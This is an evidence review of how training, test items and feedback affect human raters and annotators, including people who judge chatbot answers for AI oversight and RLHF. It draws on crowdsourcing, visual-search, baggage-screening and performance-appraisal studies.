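Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase (2015), in *Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, compared training workers before a task with training them during it. The 1,200 workers did four kinds of task, such as detecting spam and transcribing images. Some had to finish training before they started, while others were trained whenever they got a known-answer question wrong. Trained workers performed up to 5% better than untrained ones and finished up to 41% faster.

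"Up to" describes the best result, so the typical gain was probably smaller. The training also removed malicious workers, so it is again hard to tell how much of the gain came from learning and how much from selection. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that every question had a known answer in the version that trained workers on the job. A real project couldn't do this, because it needs raters for questions without known answers.

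### What test items teach by accident

Test items can teach raters things that the organiser never intended. One of these is which answer is the most common.

Le and colleagues randomly assigned 255 workers to five sets of test items. The workers judged whether products matched a search. For example, a phone case does not match a search for "iphone". About 83% of the real results were "not matching", but the share among the test items ranged from 8% to 84% across the sets. Workers who got a test item wrong saw the right answer and the reason for it.

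Individual workers were most accurate (79.0%) when the test items had nearly the same mix of answers as the real work, and least accurate (69.0%) when only 8% of the test items were "not matching". A realistic mix therefore seems better, though part of what workers learned from it may have been to guess the common answer, since a worker who chose "not matching" every time would have scored 83%.

The result changed when the researchers took a majority vote on each product. The most balanced set of test items then did best, at 87.7%, against 85% for the realistic one. Le and colleagues report no significance tests, so this may be chance. A plausible explanation is that voting cancels out mistakes that different people make on different products, but not a habit they have all learned.

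In *Human biases in body measurement estimation*, Martynov, Garimella and West (2020) asked crowd workers to guess people's height and weight from photographs. In one version, workers learned the true figures after every guess. This feedback reduced the average error in a single guess of weight from 11.4 kg to 10.4 kg. Workers who received it kept improving as they saw more photographs, while workers without it did not. The benefit was smaller when the researchers averaged many people's guesses for each photograph. Among workers from Europe and the United States, feedback reduced the error in these averaged weight guesses only from 8.8 kg to 8.1 kg. Feedback may also pull people towards the last answer they saw.

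However, workers who got feedback usually guessed better when the previous photograph showed someone of the same sex and a similar size. Without feedback, the previous photograph made almost no difference. The most likely explanation is that people started from the number they had just learned and adjusted it too little, although Martynov and colleagues did not test this directly. A rater who has just learned that she missed an invented citation may likewise be too suspicious of the citations in the next answer.

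The same experiment suggests how unrepresentative items could teach a longer-lasting bias. Workers from Asia, mostly India, began with an idea of normal height and weight that was below the average for the people in the photographs, and feedback moved them up towards that average. This made sense for the task, but it would presumably make them worse at judging photographs of people in India. Similarly, a rater trained on outputs from a chatbot that often invents sources may be too hard on a newer one that rarely does.

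### Errors in the answer key

Mistakes in the answer key are worse, because raters are marked wrong for correct judgements. For example, a test item might ask whether an AI solved a physics problem correctly. If the expert who wrote the key made a calculation error, a rater who works through the physics and approves the AI's correct answer will be told she was wrong.

When the answer key contains mistakes, better raters get a larger share of false error messages. Suppose the items are yes-or-no questions, the key is wrong on 5% of them, and its mistakes are independent of the rater's. A rater who is right 75% of the time will disagree with the key on 27.5% of items, including 23.75% where she is wrong and 3.75% where the key is wrong. About one in seven of her error messages will therefore be false. For a rater who is right 95% of the time, the two figures are 4.75% each, so half of her error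 messages will be false.

It is less clear how much harm incorrect feedback does. In *Feedback and Timing in a Crowdsourcing Game*, Freedman, Punjasthitkul and colleagues (2016) had 150 people decide whether a keyword described something in each of 20 images. Different groups got feedback that was right 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, but the 50% group found the game harder and felt less able to master it.

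But the game was easy. In a companion experiment with accurate feedback, people with unlimited time averaged 19.3 out of 20. Someone who can plainly see a boat in a picture can ignore a buzzer that wrongly signals an error, but a rater checking a long calculation has more reason to doubt her own answer.

Showing raters the answer key for test items at least lets them dispute it. Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend letting workers flag test items that seem faulty, which they can't do without seeing the key. An organiser could also ask an expert to recheck any item that the best raters repeatedly answer differently from the key.

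### Why accuracy misleads when failures are rare

Many of the failures that organisers most want to catch are rare. Suppose a rater checks 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful. If she approves everything, she is right 99.5% of the time but misses every harmful output.

A rater's accuracy depends on both how well she can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones and how readily she flags outputs. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, measures these separately as sensitivity and criterion. It assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of how harmful it is. Harmful outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some harmless ones look bad and some harmful ones look fine. Sensitivity, written d′ (not the same as the effect size d), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her criterion, written c, is how strong an impression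 must be before she flags an output, measured from the midpoint between the averages.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for abnormal blood cells, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The hit rate is the share of harmful outputs she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs she flags. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

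A rater with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 flags 84% of harmful outputs and 16% of harmless ones. If her criterion is 1, she flags 50% of harmful outputs and 2.3% of harmless ones.

| Criterion | Harmful outputs found (of 50) | False alarms (of 9,950) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 42 | about 1,580 | 84.1% |
| Cautious (c = 1) | 25 | about 226 | 97.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99.5% |

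Psychologists call the second criterion cautious, or conservative, meaning that the rater is reluctant to flag items, not that she is careful to avoid harm.

The rater is equally good at recognising harm in the first two rows, but her accuracy is higher when she misses half of the harmful outputs, and higher still when she stops looking for them. Showing raters their accuracy on a realistic mix of items therefore rewards them for missing failures.

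The neutral criterion isn't always better, though. It finds 17 more harmful outputs than the cautious criterion but raises about 1,350 more false alarms, or roughly 80 for each extra harmful output found. That may be worthwhile if the harmful outputs explain how to make a poison and a second reader can clear a false alarm in ten seconds, but it probably isn't if the outputs contain mild swearing.

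### Does feedback change sensitivity or only the criterion?

People become more cautious when targets are rare, even if nobody scores them on accuracy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more cautious about reporting one. This shift in their criterion averaged 1.80 on a scale similar to d. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. Smaller studies found larger criterion shifts, so the true average may be lower.

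Feedback on every item seems to make the problem worse. The shift towards caution was 0.97 larger in studies that gave such feedback than in studies that gave none, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). Comparisons between studies are weak evidence, but some experiments have tested the effect directly. Caruso and colleagues report that in the blood-cell study, rarity made both novices and experts more cautious when they got feedback, but did not significantly change their criterion when they got none.

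The earlier example helps explain why. If the rater with the neutral criterion got feedback on all 10,000 outputs, she would be told about 1,580 times that she had flagged something harmless, and only 8 times that she had missed something harmful. She would naturally conclude that she was flagging too much. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that people try to make the two kinds of mistake equally common. With a sensitivity of 2, she could do that only by flagging so rarely that she missed about 37 of the 50 harmful outputs.

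A realistic mix of test items would have much the same effect. If 1 in 200 items is harmful, a rater who completes 100 test items has a 61% chance of never seeing a harmful one.

Feedback seems to work better when the test items include many failures. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection was a burst of trials with common targets and feedback, with no feedback during the rest of the search. False alarms also rose. Caruso and colleagues describe this as a change in the criterion, or how much evidence people need before they report a target. The change persisted after the burst, and they cite a later study by Wolfe's group that found the same.

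In the false-feedback experiment, people also detected more real targets after researchers falsely told them that they had missed targets on some trials that contained none. This suggests that feedback works partly by changing people's beliefs about how common failures are. But an organiser who copied this method would risk losing raters' trust in all later feedback.

If so, planted targets might help even without feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched screens of letters for two rare targets, a T among Ls or an O among Qs. For part of the session, the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that always contained a target, and 80% of these screens had the same target. About half of the students got feedback on the extra screens. The others couldn't tell the extra screens from ordinary ones.

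On the ordinary screens, detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Feedback did not significantly change the size of this gain, so most of it probably came from targets seeming more common.

Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback, partly because it makes sure people notice the planted targets they missed. Students who got feedback found more targets over the whole session than those who didn't, 75.1% against 68.0%. But those averages include the part of the session with no planted screens and no feedback, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

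The benefit was also narrow. In another experiment, students who saw only one of the two letters on the planted screens got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that people looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often on planted screens, which may explain why. If an organiser plants only racist outputs, raters may get better at catching racism but not dangerous medical advice.

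Becker and colleagues think planted targets may improve sensitivity, because detection rose without a rise in false alarms. But their students made so few false alarms that the researchers couldn't calculate sensitivity or the criterion in the usual way. Most of the other evidence suggests a shift in the criterion instead, meaning that raters become more willing to flag outputs. This is still useful if a rater was missing harmful outputs because she expected none, but she will also send more harmless ones to the second reader.

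Sensitivity is also hard to measure because the formula for d′ is valid only if impressions of targets and non-targets vary by the same amount, which is often untrue. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, researchers asked airport screeners to flag bags more readily than they did at work. Their d′ fell, even though the instruction should have changed only their criterion. So if raters flag more after feedback and their d′ drops a little, they have not necessarily become worse at recognising harm.

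### Planted threats in airport screening

Many airports already test X-ray screeners during live work with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into images of real bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately identifies it as a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats seem less rare and gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats hardly ever turn up. Managers also use the results to monitor staff. Becker and colleagues report that screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

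Becker and colleagues also cite research that found higher detection rates in airports with the system than in airports without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. These results are encouraging because they come from people doing their real jobs. But airports with the system may have differed from the others in staff, training or equipment, and the performance data are classified. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether screeners got better at recognising threats or became more willing to stop a bag.

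*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted items in simulated breast screening and found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. An organiser who can afford either planted items or a second rater, but not both, might do as well to hire the second rater.

An organiser who does plant harmful outputs should include every kind of failure raters need to find, along with harmless test items, so that she can count hits and false alarms separately. Suppose that raters with a sensitivity of 2 flag 50% of the harmful test items before feedback and 80% afterwards. If only their criterion moved, their false-alarm rate will have risen from about 2% to about 12%. If it is still about 2%, they have become better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones.

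## Do explanations and coaching work better than marking answers right or wrong?

A rater who gets a visible test item wrong learns the right answer, but she may not learn how to get similar items right. Her organiser could also show her how an expert does the task, comment on her work, ask her to review it herself or have software point out her mistakes.

In one experiment that compared them directly, worked examples did better than marked test items. Most studies of coaching are harder to interpret because they combined coaching with other changes, such as dropping the weakest workers. These studies mainly involved crowd workers who searched the web or wrote product reviews and test questions. Two recent studies, from IBM and Uber, involved work closer to AI oversight, but neither had a proper control group.

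### Worked examples and marked attempts

In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) gave crowd workers questions that usually took several web searches to answer. Workers had to write down their answer and the steps that led to it. Raters do similar work when they trace a claim back to its source.

The researchers assigned workers in rotation to five groups. One group started without training, and the other four did two training tasks first. Everyone then got the same five questions.

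| Training | Accuracy on the five questions | Average pay for training | Share of starters who finished everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | $0 | 38% |
| Answer two extra questions, no feedback | 54% | $2.43 | 19% |
| Answer two questions, then see the right answer and an expert's solution | 51% | $2.44 | 19% |
| Read two expert solutions | 61% | $0.20 | 39% |
| Check two other workers' solutions | 55% | $1.00 | 29% |

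Reading expert solutions raised accuracy by 13 points and cost 20 cents per worker. Workers who tried the questions before seeing the same solutions gained only 3 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement over no training. Their training resembled a visible test question followed by a full explanation. Since both groups saw the same solutions, the explanations alone can't account for the larger gain from reading them first.

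Doroudi and colleagues suggest that people who have just learned their result look for their own mistake and skip the rest. They base this on Kluger and DeNisi's idea that people act only on the gaps in their performance that they pay attention to. The study's design may also have favored the examples, because workers in the example group had to wait 30 seconds before moving on, while those who had tried the questions first could click past the solution.

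The wrong answers partly support this explanation. Most of the questions had several steps, and workers often gave the answer to an intermediate step as their final answer. Workers whose own attempts had been marked made this mistake least often. On one fairly easy question where it was common, they scored 84%, against 77% for workers who read examples. But on the only question where this mistake wasn't possible, they scored 26%, well below the 43% scored by workers with no training. Marking seems to have helped workers avoid this one mistake without teaching them how to search.

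The advantage of reading examples over checking other workers' solutions was not statistically significant. The researchers report no direct test of examples against marked attempts, but among workers who finished everything, average accuracy was 61% with examples and 52% with marked attempts. Judging by the reported spread of scores, that difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Far more people dropped out of the marked group, but this probably doesn't explain its lower score, since you'd expect an hour of demanding work to drive away the least committed workers, which would raise the average of those who stayed.

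Part of the benefit may have come from learning what the organiser wanted. On a five-point scale, workers who read the examples gave them 4.08 for helping them understand the task and only 3.25 for improving their general search ability. Understanding the task still matters for rating, where guidelines are long and easy to misread. But the test questions came straight after the training, so we don't know from this experiment how long the benefit lasts.

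Expert examples also require an expert, so in a second experiment Doroudi and colleagues had workers check solutions written by other workers instead. The first experiment had suggested that people learned more from longer solutions, whether or not the solutions were correct, so the researchers gave each worker one solution of under 800 characters and then a longer one. These workers improved more than those who read expert examples.

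Length probably reflected how fully the writer had explained the search. An organiser could use length to choose training material easily, but this is risky when raters will be judging AI answers, because they might learn that longer answers are better.

### Reviewing one's own work

In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) tested whether people can coach themselves. They asked crowd workers to review six products they owned. One group got no feedback. A second group assessed each of their own reviews using a checklist, with items such as whether they had compared the product with others. For a third group, an expert filled in the same checklist and added a rating and comments while the worker wrote the next review.

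The expert, who didn't know which group a review came from, rated the reviews from 1 to 9. The average was 5.69 without feedback, 6.01 with expert feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. The difference between expert feedback and self-assessment was not significant. Self-assessors also improved by about a quarter of a point with each review, while people without feedback did not improve. Self-assessment seems more efficient, since the expert's assessments took about 60 hours over a week.

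The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. Dow and colleagues report a significant difference among the three groups (p < 0.05), but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053. Crowd workers' judgments of the same reviews did not differ significantly between the groups.

Many people also left before finishing all six reviews: 47% of those without feedback, 61% of those with expert feedback and 78% of the self-assessors. After other exclusions, the self-assessment results came from 20 of the 67 people who had started. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that poor performers may have left when they realised someone would assess their work. The steady improvement among self-assessors is better evidence of learning, because it was measured in the same people from one review to the next.

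Self-assessment measured quality poorly. Workers gave their own reviews an average of 7.9, while the expert gave the same reviews 6.1, and the two sets of ratings were weakly correlated. An organiser can ask a rater "Did you look up every source?" as a reminder, but shouldn't treat a yes as proof that she did.

People did revise more after expert feedback, changing 57% of their reviews, compared with 25% after assessing themselves. Dow and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the expert's comments were more concrete than the checklist and that workers feared losing their pay.

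### Feedback from experts and from other workers

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it matters who gives the feedback. The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about short passages. The workers tried to write questions that people could answer but AI models could not. This is somewhat like red-teaming, except that the writers never saw how a model responded.

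The baseline group only wrote questions. A second group also wrote a short explanation of each question, including what made it hard. The other two groups took a tutorial and then did three practice rounds with feedback. In one group, three experts graded a sample of each worker's questions after every round. In the other, experts graded only the first round, and the best-performing workers graded the next two.

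The feedback message gave workers their scores for difficulty and creativity next to the group average. It also included the share of their questions that graders had found ambiguous, with examples, and listed their best and worst questions. So it was closer to a detailed assessment of their work than to a lesson in writing hard questions.

To measure difficulty, the researchers compared people's accuracy with that of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. RoBERTa is long obsolete, so its scores are useful here only for comparing the four sets of questions. A large gap means that a question was hard for the model but not for people. The researchers put most weight on questions where everyone who helped set the reference answer agreed, since a model's wrong answer to an ambiguous question may reflect the ambiguity rather than a weakness in the model.

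| Group | Gap between people and model, unanimous questions | Model's accuracy on all questions | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0 points | 88.8% | $1.75 |
| Self-explanation | 5.5 points | 86.5% | $2.00 |
| Crowd feedback | 9.7 points | 81.8% | $5.00 |
| Expert feedback | 13.9 points | 81.3% | $3.76 |

On the unanimous questions, the gap with expert feedback was twice the baseline gap. Crowd feedback appears to have worked less well than expert feedback, but the difference emerged only after the researchers removed questions on which people had disagreed. On the full sets of questions, the model did almost equally badly in both feedback groups.

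That left 271 questions from the expert group and 277 from the crowd group. With so few questions, the 4.2-point difference between their gaps has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be chance. The 6.9-point difference between expert feedback and the baseline is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is less likely to be chance.

There are other reasons to think the experts gave better feedback. They agreed with each other more than the crowd graders did, scoring 0.65 against 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two graders disagree about whether a question is hard, a writer can't learn much from either. The difficulty of the crowd group's questions also rose fastest between the first and second practice rounds, just after the only round that experts had graded.

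But the experts also chose which workers stayed. Only the top 60% of workers who completed the tutorial could continue, and the researchers kept the top 80% after each practice round. Of the 150 people who completed the tutorial, 20% qualified for the final round. Those who stayed received the feedback, along with bonuses that rose from $5 to $10.

The final questions could therefore have been harder because the messages taught people to write better questions, because the weaker writers were gone, or because the remaining writers had hours of paid practice. No group received feedback alone or selection alone. The same problem affects the comparison between experts and crowd workers, since experts may have been better at picking good writers.

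An organiser who only wants hard questions may not care much about the reason but will care about the price. Expert feedback took about 30 minutes of expert time per worker, and counting that time raises its cost from $3.76 to $4.23 per question. Crowd feedback cost more than the table's figure for expert feedback because the researchers paid five graders for every question.

Most of the extra cost was for training, and trained writers cost no more per question than the baseline group. Excluding expert time, training cost about $2 for each of 1,580 questions, or roughly $3,200. If the same people had written ten times as many questions, training would have added about 20 cents to each.

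Asking people to explain their own questions did not help. Of 100 explanations the researchers read, 48 were copies or near-copies of others, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". The rest were usually much better. These workers could write anything in an open text box, and nobody rewarded them for good explanations, whereas Dow and colleagues' self-assessors had to answer specific questions about their work. Raters who have to justify every rating may also paste in stock phrases.

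### Changing the task

Experts can also improve the instructions. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021), linguists looked for weaknesses in a whole dataset and revised the task to fix them.

Crowd workers read a text and wrote one statement that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Datasets made this way often contain giveaways, such as words that people keep using in their incorrect statements. A model can then guess that a statement is incorrect without reading the original text.

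The work lasted five weekly rounds. A baseline group kept the same instructions throughout. For a second group, linguists reviewed the data after each round, banned some overused words and offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as writing a statement that shared no nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs with the text. A third group got the same rules and challenges and could also talk to the linguists in a chat room.

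By the end, a RoBERTa model trained on an older dataset labelled 87% of the baseline group's statements correctly, 82% of the second group's and 84% of the chat group's. The groups that got the linguists' new rules therefore wrote harder statements, but the chat room added no measurable benefit. It also nearly doubled the linguists' workload, from 10–12 hours a week to about 20. Including the linguists' time, each statement cost 31% more in the second group than in the baseline group, and 59% more in the chat group.

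This doesn't show that personal feedback is useless. In both groups with linguists, the researchers contacted workers who kept failing the challenges and explained their errors, by email in one group and mostly by chat message in the other. So the experiment tested whether a chat room adds anything to written guidance, and many workers hardly used the chat room. The number active in it fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth.

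The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. In the first round, before any new rules, the chat group wrote the easiest statements of the three groups, and the model scored 86% on them. The model's final score on that group's statements was 84%, two points lower, while its score for the other group with linguists stayed at 82%. But each first-round score is based on only about 500 statements, so differences this small may be noise.

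New rules can improve data without making anyone more skilled. If an organiser bans a word that gives away the answer, the word disappears from the data at once, but it may come back when the ban ends. Parrish and colleagues also found no general benefit beyond the weaknesses the linguists had targeted, and models trained on the harder data did no better on other datasets.

Still, adding a rule to the guidelines may be the best response when many people make the same mistake. If half the raters on a project pass invented citations, adding "search for the title of every source" is quicker than writing to each of them. Extra rules may not make the job less pleasant either. About 85% of workers who got the linguists' rules said the task was more enjoyable than typical crowd work, compared with 88% of the chat group and 68% of the baseline group.

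### Direct contact and feedback through a vendor

Many raters have no contact with the people who will use their work. Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, followed two groups of annotators for about a year at IBM. The annotators' work was close to ordinary AI oversight. They created test conversations by asking questions of a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. They then checked whether the documents were relevant, searched for better ones and corrected the chatbot's answers.

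Seven annotators worked at IBM and talked to the researchers directly, through messages and video calls. Forty others worked for an outside company, and the researchers sent feedback for them in batches to a company representative, who decided how to pass it on.

In a pilot, both groups produced short conversations that were too easy for the chatbot. The IBM group averaged 3.7 turns and the outside group 4.0, where a turn is a question and its answer. The researchers asked both groups for harder questions and showed them examples. In the main task, the IBM group averaged 7.6 turns and corrected 7.0 answers per conversation, against 4.2 turns and 3.0 corrections for the outside group. Reviewers accepted 87% of the IBM group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's. They also accepted 72% of the conversations in a set that an AI had written without human help.

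Direct feedback may have caused some of this difference, but pay may have too. IBM paid its own annotators by the hour, while the outside annotators earned a fixed amount for each accepted conversation and nothing extra for making it longer. The IBM group reported spending 60–75 minutes on a conversation and the outside group 30–45 minutes, which works out to about nine minutes per turn in both groups. The outside annotators seem to have stopped earlier more than rushed each turn, as you'd expect from people paid per conversation. They also corrected a smaller share of the chatbot's answers, so the groups differed in more than length.

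The IBM annotators were also more experienced. Five of the seven had done annotation for at least five years, while two-thirds of the outside annotators who answered a survey had done it for less than three. Experience alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the groups produced similar conversations in the pilot. But experienced people may be better at using feedback.

Another problem with the acceptance rates is that the IBM annotators did the reviewing and may have preferred conversations written in their own group's style. On the other hand, the outside company had rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations before IBM's reviewers saw the rest, which should have raised the outside annotators' acceptance rate. Rosenthal and colleagues say that this was not a controlled study.

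Direct contact most clearly benefited the researchers. The IBM annotators told them which instructions were confusing, and the researchers found that the outside group had many of the same problems. The researchers used the comments to improve the guidelines and training videos for everyone. So a developer that can't talk to all its raters could still learn a lot from talking to a few.

### Automated coaching

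Software can give detailed feedback to thousands of people while they work. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber tested on annotators who write text for training AI models. The software breaks a project's guidelines into separate rules and checks each draft against them, usually in about two seconds. Annotators can ignore its warnings. Ordinary code checks things like word counts, while AI models check for a greeting or a professional tone.

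During a month of real use, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the errors the system flagged and dismissed the rest as false alarms. Malreddy and colleagues present this as evidence that immediate feedback prevents mistakes from reaching the final check.

The 82% figure is evidence that annotators corrected their mistakes when warned, but not that they learned to avoid them. An annotator who forgot the greeting in every conversation and added it after each warning would be counted as a success every time. The paper doesn't report whether annotators got fewer warnings on their first drafts over time, or how they did without the software. The study had no control group, and Malreddy and colleagues say that practice and changes to the interface may have affected the figure.

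The figure doesn't prove that the warnings were right, either. The researchers also tested the system on artificial conversations with one planted error each, and more than a third of its warnings were false. All of its warnings about formatting were correct, as were 91% of those about simple rules, but only 40% of those about subjective rules such as tone.

Yet annotators on the real project dismissed only 18%. Perhaps their drafts contained more real errors than the artificial drafts did, or a larger share of formatting mistakes, which the software catches reliably. Annotators may also have sometimes changed correct work because the software flagged it.

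*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, found that people who saw an AI's suggested labels moved their own labels towards the AI's. They also felt more confident in their work but did not work faster. The tasks were subjective, and people saw the suggestions before making their own judgement rather than after. Even so, people may accept most of an AI's suggestions because they trust the software, whether or not it deserves their trust.

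Automated coaching could be especially risky when raters are judging AI outputs. If the coach is built on a model similar to the one that wrote the answer, it may miss a citation that the other model invented, and a rater who gets no warning may stop checking. Human trials offer little evidence on this. For example, *It's Not Just Labeling* (Li, Powell and Hammond, 2025) studied AI feedback on image labels using computer-generated drawings and no human participants.

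For now, warnings are safest when they cover clear rules that people forget, such as using a required format or citing a source. Warnings about tone or helpfulness are much less reliable, and Malreddy and colleagues recommend treating them only as suggestions.

### Source, specificity and timing

Dow and colleagues divide feedback by who gives it, how detailed it is and when it arrives. Of these, who gives it has been tested best. Expert feedback produced the strongest results in Nangia and colleagues' experiment, but experts don't always need to give it in person. In Dow and colleagues' study, people assessed their own work using a checklist based on expert criteria, and in Doroudi and colleagues' study, workers learned from solutions that an expert had to write only once. An organiser with little expert time may get more from a good checklist and a few worked examples than from comments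 on everyone's work.

None of these studies gave one group a bare verdict and another the same verdict with an explanation, so none isolated the effect of detail. Doroudi and colleagues came closest to showing the limits of detail, because the same detailed solutions helped much more when people read them without first attempting the question. They suggest asking people whose attempt has just been marked to compare their approach with the expert's. This might make people read the whole solution, but Doroudi and colleagues did not test it.

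There is even less evidence about when to give feedback. No study randomly assigned people to immediate or delayed feedback, although speed is the main selling point of Uber's system. Fast human feedback is also hard to provide. Dow and colleagues excluded 52 participants because the expert had not assessed their work in time.

A worked example can help people before they have made a mistake, which is the most useful result on timing. An organiser could show a new rater how an expert traces a citation from start to finish, then comment individually only on the errors she still makes.

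## Can feedback help when raters disagree and there is no agreed right answer?

An expert can show a rater how to trace a citation because the cited article either exists or doesn't. Other judgements can't be checked this way, and two people may read the same pair of answers carefully and choose differently. The organiser has to decide whether either of them needs correcting.

Feedback can reduce disagreement between raters when there is no agreed right answer, but sometimes the developer needs to know about that disagreement. Most of the evidence comes from job appraisal, language testing and image labelling. Researchers have studied disagreement about AI answers, but without giving the raters feedback.

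### Why raters disagree

Suppose ten raters compare two chatbot answers, and seven prefer answer A. The other three could have chosen B for quite different reasons.

Raters may disagree because one of them was careless. For example, a rater in a hurry might choose answer B without looking up its citation, which is invented. If she saw the pair again with more time, she would choose answer A.

Raters also disagree when the standard is unclear. Suppose raters are told to choose "the more helpful answer". Answer A is correct but only two sentences long, while answer B explains the whole subject but gets a minor date wrong. Careful raters will split because nobody has told them how much a wrong date matters. Most will agree once they are told.

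Raters also differ in their values and experience. For example, a user asks for a joke for a retirement party, and one answer makes fun of old people's memories. Most raters find it affectionate, but one who looks after a parent with dementia finds it cruel. She has read the joke properly and understood the guidelines.

Suppose the organiser tells the three raters that most people chose A. The careless rater gets a useful warning if the majority is right. The rater with the unclear guidelines learns how other people read them. But the rater who disliked the joke learns only that her reaction is unusual. If she wants to avoid more such messages, or if her pay depends on agreement, she will start to report what she expects others to think.

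This loses information that the developer can't recover later. RLHF usually assumes a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, as Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, explains. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores represents how strongly people prefer one to the other:

score of A − score of B = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the reward model's gap between them is ln(70/30) = 0.85. If feedback leads most of the minority to vote with the majority, so that 95% choose A, the gap becomes ln(95/5) = 2.94. That is about three and a half times as large, although nobody's taste has changed.

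An organiser can't tell from the votes alone which cause led raters to disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of AI answers, with two students per pair. The students judged each pair twice, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better answer. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

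When they chose between answers, the two students made the same choice (A, B or no preference) on 59% of pairs. The students' choices matched those implied by their own scores on 60% of pairs, so each student agreed with themselves across the two formats about as often as the two agreed with each other when choosing. Only about a quarter of the strongest disagreements in one format were also strong disagreements in the other.

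Much of the disagreement probably came from the format or from inconsistency. If stable differences in values had caused most of it, the same students should have disagreed about the same answers both times. But some of the mismatch arises simply because some raters score more generously than others. Two raters might strongly disagree on an answer's score, giving it 5 and 2, and still both prefer it to the alternative. The students were also all on one course, so their values may have varied less than the public's.

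Before an organiser treats a disagreement as a mistake or a clash of values, it's worth asking the raters to judge the item again and explain their choice.

### Frame-of-reference training

Managers who assess employees also have to apply vague standards, such as "shows initiative". Psychologists developed frame-of-reference training to give them a common understanding of what each standard means. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, describe versions that vary in length and structure, but the usual steps would look something like this for AI answers:

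1. The trainer explains the dimensions that raters will score, such as accuracy and safety, and what belongs under each. An invented citation, for instance, counts against accuracy.
2. The trainer shows examples at different levels. In one answer, every source supports its claim. In another, a source exists but doesn't support the claim, and in a third, the source is invented.
3. Raters score some new answers on their own.
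4. The trainer reveals the experts' scores and the reasons for them, and the group discusses where its own scores differed.

Two meta-analyses found that this training makes ratings more accurate. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report effect sizes of d = 0.83 for Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994) and d = 0.50 for Roch, Woehr and colleagues' *Rater training revisited* (2012). A randomly chosen trained rater would be more accurate than a randomly chosen untrained one about 72% of the time with the larger effect and 64% with the smaller.

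The smaller estimate is probably the better guide, since the 2012 meta-analysis included over four times as many studies. The two estimates also used different measures of accuracy, and Roch and colleagues found that training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in differential accuracy, roughly how well a rater distinguishes better from worse performers on each dimension. That is encouraging for AI oversight, where raters mostly need to tell better answers from worse ones.

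"Accuracy" in these studies means closeness to experts' scores. Some researchers prefer to call those scores "true score estimates", because experts can be wrong or disagree. The training teaches people to judge as the experts do, which is what an organiser wants if the problem is an unclear standard. It would also teach raters to like the joke about old people's memories if the experts all liked it.

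It is hard to tell how much of the benefit of training comes from feedback. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment*, a study of teachers marking students' writing, points out that earlier training programmes combined feedback on accuracy with videos, discussions and example texts, and never compared the feedback with practice alone.

*Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) separated the parts of frame-of-reference training and compared them with a more carefully designed control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The training content made raters agree with each other more but did not make them more accurate than the control group, so measuring only agreement would have made that content look successful.

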